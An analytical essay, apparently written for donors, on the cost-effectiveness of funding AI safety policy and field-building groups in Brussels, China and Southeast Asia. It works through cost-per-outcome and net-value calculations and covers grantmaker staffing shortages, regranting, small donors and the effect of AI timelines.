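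The disagreement is therefore largely about how often companies apply a European rule everywhere. Suppose a European rule is worth 80% as much as an American one if companies apply it worldwide, and 10% as much if they apply it only in Europe. The Brussels team costs a third as much as the Washington team, so to be more cost-effective its rule must be worth more than a third as much on average, which requires a chance of worldwide adoption above one in three. If the Commission enforced its rule only half the time and Washington always enforced its own, the required chance would rise to about 81%.

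It is uncertain whether the EU will enforce its AI rules. On 9 July 2026, CeSIA and six other European organisations sent the European Commission's president an open letter calling on Europe to apply them. The researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed, as did Brando Benifei, one of the two members of the European Parliament who led its work on the AI Act.

Governments can also weaken a rule after adopting it. The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for systems in sensitive fields such as policing and elections from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for regulated products such as industrial machinery to August 2028. CeSIA's *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* calls this a dangerous precedent. The postponement doesn't cover the rules for general-purpose models, which matter more for catastrophic risk. A 16-month delay to those rules would remove about 26% of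 their value, at the 20% discount rate the Center for AI Safety used for research.

According to The Brussels Times' *Large companies spent over €380 million on EU lobbying in 2025*, two watchdog groups found that the technology sector spent €73 million on EU lobbying in a year, more than any other sector. The count includes only companies and trade bodies that declare at least €1 million each. The spending suggests that EU decisions affect profits, but it is weaker evidence that they affect catastrophic risk. It also makes a two-point change harder to achieve, since the $1 million team's budget would be about 1% of the sector's spending.

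### What Asian governments decide

The argument for Washington also applies to Beijing, because the Chinese government has authority over China's leading developers. Chinese leaders also talk about the risks more than they used to. AI safety was one of the four pillars of President Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar statements by Chinese experts, including a warning to the UN Security Council by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences that AI could cause human extinction. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, so it was looking for encouraging signs.

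China and the United States agreed in May 2026 to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) says this could end a two-year freeze in direct contact. Advice in Beijing that made an agreement between the two countries more likely could be worth more than any European rule. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* gives sceptics' reasons for doubt. The only earlier round of talks, in Geneva in 2024, made no meaningful progress, and China sent a delegation led by diplomats instead of technical experts. Critics expect Beijing to use new talks to complain about export controls, and neither side could easily verify the other's compliance.

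China also has no single AI law for a policy group to influence. In essays summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan argues that the government now prefers to adapt many existing laws, for example by revising the road traffic law to cover assisted driving. Each change may be easier to influence than a general AI law but is worth less.

China also divides responsibility for AI among ministries. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, names the industry ministry as the best contact for technical standards and the foreign ministry for international agreements. Someone with good contacts in one may have none in the other.

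Tokyo and Singapore have less direct power over leading developers, so their value probably lies in diplomacy and in rules that neighbours copy. Japan began the Hiroshima process as chair of the G7. In Southeast Asia, governments have announced a regional AI safety network. Gonzalez reports in *The ASEAN AI Safety Network to advance AI safety for the region* that Malaysia's digital ministry welcomed the network as a way to promote safer AI. A small organisation might noticeably change how such a network works, because fewer groups compete for officials' attention there than in Brussels. It is much less clear whether the network can affect a model trained in California or Hangzhou.

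### Four organisations and their claims

CeSIA planned to spend $338,000 in its first 12 months from 2024: $212,000 for the equivalent of six full-time staff, $74,000 for programmes and $52,000 for everything else. The total is about $56,000 per full-time post, less than a fifth of the Berkeley organisation's $300,000. But CeSIA relied on more than 15 volunteers, whose time is not counted in the budget, and its staff divided their work between policy, research and training. It has since sought much larger sums. In December 2025, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy recommended it for $2 million over two years, though the money had not yet arrived.

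CeSIA's main claim, as stated in 2026, is that the EU's Code of Practice incorporates its contributions, but it doesn't say which passages. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and their statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes nine months of work on the safety chapter. Other groups were involved, including SaferAI, another French non-profit, and any of them may have proposed the same wording. An outsider would need CeSIA's submission and the successive drafts to tell whether the submission changed anything.

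The evidence that other institutions take CeSIA seriously is better. The Paris Peace Forum (2026), which brings governments and other organisations together on international problems, ran a consultation with CeSIA that drew on researchers and funders in ten countries. CeSIA also co-led an appeal for international limits on AI, which Bengio presented at the UN Security Council. CeSIA's recruitment post lists 11 former heads of state among the signatories, but the campaign's own site, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, lists 11 "former heads of state and ministers".

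CeSIA's *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines* asked for up to $400,000 to turn the appeal into agreements during 2026. Its publicly verifiable targets included a G7 statement in June and a UN General Assembly resolution in September. If the full budget raised the chance of a resolution by one percentage point, each expected resolution would cost $40 million. That is less than the hypothetical Brussels team's $50 million per rule, but General Assembly resolutions don't normally bind governments. The proposal quotes an expert who saw a significant chance of success, and also lists him as a CeSIA adviser. The lowest of its seven levels of success requires only that CeSIA document what it did.

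The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, is far larger. It spent €7.28 million in 2025 and had the equivalent of 35 full-time staff, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). That is €208,000 (about $239,000) per full-time position, or 80% of the Berkeley figure. Income covered €5.58 million of the spending, and reserves covered the rest. On this evidence, access to officials is a stronger reason than low costs to base a policy organisation in Brussels.

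The think tank says one of its reports helped move a "CERN for AI", a joint European research centre modelled on the particle physics laboratory, to the top of the EU agenda. But the Commission's president had suggested the idea in 2024, before the think tank published either of its reports on it, so the think tank can claim credit for at most part of the later progress. An Italian financial newspaper ran a feature on the research, so people did notice it. The think tank's annual report also includes praise from politicians and officials, which it selected.

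AI is one of the organisation's four programmes, and the annual report doesn't give its share of spending. If the share were a quarter, the programme would cost about €1.8 million. If that money raised by two percentage points the chance that a European research centre is created, the cost per expected centre would be €91 million. If it raised the chance by 0.2 points, the cost would be €910 million. Nothing published helps a funder choose between those figures. The centre could also speed up AI development, so its value for safety might be small or negative.

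AI Safety Asia, a non-profit founded in 2024, has published a budget for one project. It asked for $60,000 to hold a ministerial session on AI emergencies at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, followed by two or three private calls with governments and a short memo. It defined success in advance as three or four concrete proposals developed with governments or institutions, at least one of them backed by a senior decision-maker. Meeting that target would have cost $15,000 to $20,000 per proposal.

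Only $2,500 of the $60,000 for AI Safety Asia's project was for overheads. At the Centre for Future Generations, direct project costs are just under half of spending. If the same were true of AI Safety Asia, the project would cost at least $115,000 with overheads included, or about $29,000 to $38,000 per proposal. A proposal is still several steps away from a government decision.

AI Safety Asia (2026) reported in a press release that the session took place, which isn't independent confirmation. Holding a session is also much easier than winning a minister's support. Outside bodies have confirmed other work by AI Safety Asia. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025), a report by AI Safety Asia and a Brookings author. The Paris Peace Forum's *RAISE SEA* (2025) lists a project in which AI Safety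 Asia uses scenarios to help Southeast Asian leaders prepare for AI emergencies.

Concordia AI, which has offices in Beijing and Singapore, doesn't appear to publish a budget or a staff count. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reports that the organisation used the Shanghai conference in July 2026 to launch a new version of its platform for monitoring the risks of advanced models. The new version is a substantial output, but showing an effect on policy would require evidence that an official acted on it.

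Concordia's access to officials is easier to confirm. According to GovAI's profile *Brian Tse*, Concordia's founder advises the Shanghai conference on AI governance and sits on the safety committee of a Chinese industry alliance. Tse is a GovAI affiliate, so GovAI isn't a disinterested source. SGInnovate's *Frontier AI Safety in 2026* (2026) announced an event in Singapore that Concordia hosted with support from Singapore's media and technology regulator. Few organisations in Berkeley or London could work with officials in both China and Singapore.

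| Organisation | Published cost | Claimed outcome | Outside confirmation | Cost per outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CeSIA, Paris | $338,000 planned for the first year | Contributions to the EU's Code of Practice | Of its standing only | Unknown, because its effect on the Code is unknown |
| Centre for Future Generations, Brussels | €7.28 million in 2025, 35 staff | Helped promote a "CERN for AI" | Press coverage of the research | Unknown, because the AI share and the effect are unknown |
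| AI Safety Asia | $60,000 for one project | Ministerial session at a summit | Of other work only | $15,000–20,000 per proposal, if it met its target |
| Concordia AI, Beijing and Singapore | None | Risk-monitoring platform | Of its access only | Unknown, because the cost is unknown |

The table can't be used to rank the four organisations, because none of the claims comes with an estimate of how likely the result would have been without the organisation. Cost per outcome can be calculated only for the smallest project, and that figure is based on a target.

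SaferAI's founder made a more specific claim in a talk, *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025), saying that SaferAI co-wrote the risk management framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42 could confirm or deny this, which no single party could do for a line in the EU's Code. SaferAI sought $300,000 on Manifund, a site where donors support individual projects, but its page there gave no annual budget. Its accounts would have understated its cost anyway, because its founder had drawn no salary and lived on other grants. Adam Gleave, an outside grantmaker, wrote on the page that he thought SaferAI had quickly become a reputable source on risk management, but he worried about its leaders' inexperience. He gave it most of his remaining budget of about $125,000.

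Cost per outcome is even harder to estimate for the Simon Institute in Geneva. Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* describes it as supporting people who work on the UN's Global Digital Compact and scientific panel on AI. Several organisations could have given such support, and diplomats rarely say whose advice they took.

### American money in European institutions

An office near officials is less useful if they distrust its funding. Most of Talos's budget has come from Coefficient Giving, through Good Ventures. Talos says governments and think tanks can be sensitive about who pays the external fellows they host, and that legal or internal rules may prevent them from accepting staff funded entirely by one American donor. It says this is probably the main obstacle to new kinds of placement, and has sought €200,000 from other donors for placements in European government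 institutions.

Talos also lists the effect of its funding source as an uncertainty. It says early evidence suggests that the source matters, though not decisively for every role, and that a wider mix of donors makes sensitive placements easier. It doesn't report how many institutions have refused a fellow because of its funding source.

The cost of the obstacle also depends on whether government placements do more good than think-tank ones, which Talos finds plausible but unproven. At Talos's quoted price of €20,000 per placement, €200,000 pays for ten. If a government placement is worth 30% more, ten of them are worth as much as 13 in think tanks, so being confined to think tanks costs the equivalent of three placements, or €60,000. If the two kinds are equally valuable and think tanks have room for all ten fellows, the donor's nationality costs nothing. A reader also asked whether a Talos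 fellow does more to reduce risk than the person the institution would otherwise have taken.

One experienced adviser to donors guessed that more than 20 think tanks outside the United States don't want to appear influenced by an American organisation. The adviser also estimated that these think tanks, and several other kinds of group that the field's largest donor was not fully funding, had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times as high to get money elsewhere. For a think tank with this concern, money from a European donor may achieve more than the same amount from California.

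The Centre for Future Generations also limits its funding sources. According to its *Our funding* page, it takes no primary funding from governments or companies and none from political parties, and it is trying to find funders beyond the foundations that first supported it. Finding and reporting to many small donors takes staff time, so independence raises the fully loaded cost. SaferAI has said it can't publicly disclose a full list of its funders, which could be awkward when an official wants to know who is behind a proposal.

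### Foreign money in China

In China, both law and suspicion restrict foreign funding. Since 2017, a foreign non-profit working in mainland China has had to either register an office with the police, sponsored by an approved Chinese body, or run temporary activities of up to a year through a Chinese partner, which must notify the authorities first. The law also treats Hong Kong groups as foreign. It bans foreign non-profits from carrying out or funding political activities but doesn't define "political" precisely, so an ordinary campaign for a new rule carries a legal risk that it wouldn't in Brussels.

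People and organisations in mainland China may not accept money from a foreign non-profit that has neither registered nor given notice of the activity, so an American funder can't avoid the rules by paying a local group. Universities and research institutes can often work with foreign counterparts under separate rules, which makes joint technical research easier to arrange than advocacy. Some projects in China can accept donations only from Chinese citizens.

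Access to policy-making also depends on established institutions. China's main AI safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a coalition of existing Chinese organisations that represents the country abroad and advises the government, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It doesn't seem designed to test advanced models itself, and its exact relationship with the government is unclear. Because it is a coalition, the government didn't have to choose one favoured institute, but a newcomer, especially one with foreign money, depends on an invitation from a member.

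These limits reduce the change in probability in the formula. If a $1 million group in Beijing could add only 0.2 points to the chance of a decision, each expected decision would cost $500 million and would have to be worth more than ten times as much as the Brussels rule. A decision that bound China's leading developers or secured an agreement with Washington could plausibly be worth that much. But if officials saw the group as an instrument of foreign influence, they might trust its proposals less, and the change in probability would then be negative.

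## When money is not the scarcest resource

A funder who will run out of money before running out of good proposals should rank organisations by cost per outcome. With $9 million a year and plenty of organisations like the two in the running example, the funder could support five in Prague and get 35 outcomes, or three in Berkeley and get 30. But if only one person in the field could lead either organisation, the funder has to choose between ten outcomes in Berkeley and seven in Prague, and at least $6 million goes unspent.

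### Value minus cost

When two organisations need the same scarce person, the funder should pick the one with the larger net value:

net value = number of outcomes × value of one outcome − cost.

The value of an outcome is the most the funder would be willing to pay for one. If that value is V, Berkeley is the better choice when

10V − $3.0 million > 7V − $1.8 million,

which simplifies to V > $400,000, the extra cost of each of Berkeley's three additional outcomes. Berkeley can therefore be the better choice even though Prague's outcomes are cheaper on average.

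| Value of one outcome | Berkeley's net value | Prague's net value | If the funder can have only one | If the funder can have both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | −$500,000 | −$50,000 | Neither | Neither |
| $280,000 | −$200,000 | $160,000 | Prague | Prague only |
| $350,000 | $500,000 | $650,000 | Prague | Both |
| $400,000 | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | Equal | Both |
| $500,000 | $2.0 million | $1.7 million | Berkeley | Both |
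| $1,000,000 | $7.0 million | $5.2 million | Berkeley | Both |

The last column applies when the organisations don't compete for anything scarce. The funder should then support each one that is worth its cost. If an outcome is worth $500,000, supporting only Berkeley would mean giving up $1.7 million of net value.

The threshold is sensitive to Prague's output. If Prague produced eight outcomes instead of seven, Berkeley would be the better choice only if an outcome were worth more than $600,000. If Prague produced nine, the threshold would be $1.2 million. The threshold also rises if some of the outcomes would have happened without the organisations. If Prague produced seven outcomes and each organisation caused 30% of its own, Berkeley would be the better choice only if each outcome caused were worth more than $1.33 million.

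Organisations may also need different amounts of the scarce person's time. Suppose a senior researcher would have to spend two days a week on the Berkeley organisation but only one on the Prague organisation. If an outcome is worth $500,000, each day a week the researcher spends produces $1.0 million of net value in Berkeley and $1.7 million in Prague. Prague is then the better choice if the researcher has an equally good use for the other day.

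For a funder with a tight budget, the value of an outcome is the next-best proposal's cost per outcome. If that is $280,000, the rule favours Prague, as ranking by cost per outcome does. The figure rises as more money becomes available for the same proposals. Some funders set a minimum standard instead. Coefficient Giving wants each dollar to do at least 2,000 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Such a standard also implies a maximum price for an outcome, though nobody has worked out what it would be for an AI safety paper.

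### How much money there is

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. The $1.2 million a funder saves by choosing Prague is about 0.12% of $1 billion.

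The largest of these grants is $160 million for Resolution, the alignment research organisation that Timaeus merged into. That amount would cover the Prague organisation's costs for 89 years. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, is due to get over $70 million for two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, is due to get $68 million for three years. Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, raised $50 million for two years.

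Coefficient Giving says that a lack of staff time is the main thing stopping it from doing more. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026), one of its managing directors wrote that a new grantmaker would probably direct over $30 million in their first year. Without that hire, he wrote, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. 80,000 Hours has heard from other major funders that a lack of staff limits their giving too. But Muehlhauser was advertising jobs, and Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder, so neither he nor 80,000 Hours is a neutral source.

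The blogger Scott Alexander, who sometimes makes grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), was sceptical. He replied that he could immediately name five organisations, including MATS and Apollo Research, that could each put another $10 million to good use. If giving money away were that easy, he couldn't see why Coefficient Giving needed more grantmakers. Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation might still lack money:

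- It wants other funders besides Coefficient Giving, and their money is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard.
- It has only recently found a use for more money, and grantmakers can't keep reassessing every organisation.
- It is waiting for a grantmaker to assess it.

Staff shortages explain the last two, but cost still matters in the first two. An organisation that just misses the standard at Berkeley prices might meet it at Prague prices.

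Money was tighter in early 2024. An organiser of AI Safety Camp wrote then that the field had neglected cost-effectiveness because it had so much money, and could no longer afford to. Some organisations were still waiting for money promised before the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor, or feared having to return money they had already spent. An organisation with low costs can last longer when funding falls. A $3 million reserve would last the Prague organisation 20 months and the Berkeley one 12.

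Some small organisations still report funding gaps. Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, set out two budgets for 2026 in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025): a basic one of $4.1 million for about 13 full-time posts and a larger one of $5.1 million for 16. It said its hiring would depend partly on funding.

Much more money may be coming. Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their stakes, worth $112 billion at that price. But KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* notes that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the following spring. Much of the money will presumably go to other causes.

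Plentiful money also changes how much an organisation should spend. Coefficient Giving encourages strong grantees to spend more on computing and salaries. Suppose Prague gave each of its ten staff a $30,000 rise, costing about $405,000 with payroll taxes, and produced one more outcome as a result. The rise would be worthwhile for any funder who valued an outcome at more than $405,000, even though it would increase Prague's average cost per outcome from $257,000 to $276,000.

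### Mentors and other senior people

The clearest shortage is of experienced people. The commenter from MATS wrote in reply to the 2026 audit of talent programmes that strong mentors seem much rarer than strong fellows. Żurek reaches a similar conclusion in her review of talent constraints. If all of the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows she expects to graduate in 2026 stayed in the field, they would need roughly 670 to 830 supervisors, with three fellows per supervisor.

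Żurek also found shortages of research managers, heads of operations and grantmakers. She acknowledged that she had been in the field for only four months and relied heavily on posts by MATS and by Coefficient Giving's grantmakers, so her review doesn't independently confirm their claims. But a young field that trains people in ten-week programmes would plausibly be short of very experienced people.

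A funder choosing between Berkeley and Prague needs to know where the senior people would come from. If the Prague organisation would hire a research lead away from a Berkeley one, the two are competing and the $400,000 threshold applies. If it would recruit a professor from a Czech university who would never have moved to California, they aren't competing and the funder can support both. In that case, the cheaper location is valuable mainly because it adds a supervisor to the field.

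The shortage of mentors also reduces the advantage of cheaper training programmes. An extra fellow in Prague may cost 19% ($9,500) less than one in Berkeley, but if both need an hour a week from the same mentor, the funder should usually choose the fellow who would gain more from that hour, even if that fellow costs more.

### The fixed cost of assessing a grant

Grantmakers' time is scarce too, and assessing a small grant can take almost as long as assessing a large one. The earlier correction for a funder's time included only the cost of employing the grantmaker. When good proposals are waiting, the larger loss is the grants the grantmaker doesn't have time to make.

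At $30 million a year and 220 working days, a grantmaker moves about $136,000 a day. If those grants are worth twice what they cost, each day spent on something else also loses $136,000 of net value. Assessing either organisation for ten days would therefore cost $1.36 million, and adding this to the budgets gives

- Berkeley: ($3.0 million + $1.36 million) ÷ 10 = $436,000 per outcome
- Prague: ($1.8 million + $1.36 million) ÷ 7 = $452,000 per outcome.

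Prague loses its lead because it has fewer outcomes to spread the fixed cost over. The two tie when an assessment costs $1.0 million. This result depends heavily on the assumption that grants are worth twice their cost. If they are worth only 20% more than they cost, a grantmaker's day is worth $27,000 and Prague stays ahead, at $296,000 per outcome against $327,000. Prague is also cheaper under the original assumption if grants are longer, with one ten-day assessment every three years, at $322,000 against $345,000.

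Very small grants are the hardest to justify when grantmakers' time is scarce. If the Serbian hub's request for $30,000 took three days to assess, the hub would have to be worth nearly 15 times its cost to justify that time.

Distance probably makes vetting applicants more work. 80,000 Hours says that grantmakers check applicants' claims with former colleagues and neutral experts. A grantmaker in San Francisco may know several people who have worked with an applicant in Berkeley but nobody who has worked with one in Belgrade.

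The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) gives rough figures from which to calculate how different funders use their staff.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants | Average grant | Staff | Given per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 226 | $1.8 million | 70 | $5.7 million |
| SFF | $35 million | 89 | $393,000 | 8 | $4.4 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | $370,000 | 2 | $5.0 million |
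| Manifund | $6 million | 234 | $26,000 | 1 | $6.0 million |

The staff numbers are more recent than the grants, so dividing the grants by staff understates how much Coefficient Giving moved per employee when it was smaller. If its 226 grants had been as small as Manifund's, they would have totalled under $6 million. Manifund still moves as much per employee as any other funder, because individual donors and outside volunteers choose most of its grants, and the table doesn't count their time.

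### Regranting

Regranting, in which a donor gives a knowledgeable person a budget to distribute, is one way to make small grants without many full-time grantmakers. Manifund (2026) has run such a programme for AI safety every year since 2023. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million, an average of about $154,000 each. Manifund argues that someone's first $100,000 of grants will often be better spent than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because people notice opportunities in their own field or city that a foundation would miss.

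The best example in Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) is Timaeus, which received its first $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors in August 2023. The paper estimates the return by treating Timaeus like a start-up. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million grant, or $32 million, and divides this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023, which gives a 53-fold increase. On that basis, the $143,000 is now worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's regranting has cost so far.

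The result depends heavily on the calculation's assumptions. Crediting Timaeus with 10% instead of 20% halves the figure to $3.8 million, and counting only Resolution's base grant reduces it to about $5.15 million, just short of the programme's cost. The calculation also measures success by a later funder's spending, which isn't an outcome. Timaeus's founder described a more modest benefit: the early money let the team start months sooner.

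Manifund lists other successes that began with very little money. ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, was a part-time operation with a budget of $35,000 a year when regrantors gave it $38,000. It now has five full-time staff. Manifund chose these examples after seeing the results, so they don't show how the average regrant turned out.

Regranting helps cheap locations only if a regrantor knows people there. Many of Manifund's best regrantors have worked at AI companies, so most of their contacts are probably in the hubs. A regrantor living in Prague could assess a Czech project in an afternoon, and might already know whether its founder finishes what they start.

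### Donors with little money

Someone who gives $20,000 a year will run out of money long before running out of good proposals, so cost per outcome is the right measure for them to rank organisations by. In the running example, $20,000 buys 0.078 of an outcome in Prague and 0.067 in Berkeley, assuming the donation adds to what the organisation spends. If Coefficient Giving would otherwise have covered the same expense, the donation mostly saves money for a funder that has trouble spending it.

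Small donors therefore do the most good where large funders are absent. In December 2024, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* pointed to new organisations that need less than $250,000 and that a large funder with few staff can easily miss. Many projects in cheap cities are this small. Other organisations need independent money. For example, METR, which evaluates AI models, cannot accept money from the OpenAI Foundation, according to *We need unhobbled donors*. The same paper adds that funding is scarce for American groups that can lobby without the limits on ordinary charities, partly because donors can't deduct their gifts from tax.

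Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argues that a small donor's money is worth more now than it will be next year if a lot of other money will reach the same charities by then (Transformer, *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*).

### Savings and speed

Many people in the field expect AI to transform society within a few years, which makes delay harmful. Coefficient Giving says that money received today is worth more than money received in two years, because organisations need time to hire and expand. 80,000 Hours describes two researchers who left a major AI company and started a new organisation with a grant from Coefficient Giving. Both had other job offers, and would probably have taken them if the grant decision had been slower.

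A cheap location can lose its advantage if an organisation there takes longer to start producing outcomes. Suppose the Prague organisation spends its full budget from the first day but produces nothing for six months because it has to bring in senior staff from abroad, while the Berkeley organisation produces outcomes from the start at $300,000 each. Which organisation is more cost-effective then depends on how long outcomes remain useful.

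| Years in which outcomes are useful | Prague's outcomes | Prague's spending | Prague's cost per outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.5 | $3.6 million | $343,000 |
| 3.5 | 21 | $6.3 million | $300,000 |
| 5 | 31.5 | $9.0 million | $286,000 |
| 10 | 66.5 | $18.0 million | $271,000 |

If powerful AI is less than three and a half years away, the six-month delay outweighs the savings from the cheaper location. Someone who expects powerful AI in the 2040s can almost ignore the delay.

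Short timelines favour whichever organisation can start first, which won't always be the one in the hub. A Berkeley organisation may wait months for a visa or lose its preferred candidates to AI companies. With two years left, if Berkeley had the six-month delay and Prague didn't, an outcome would cost $400,000 in Berkeley and $257,000 in Prague.
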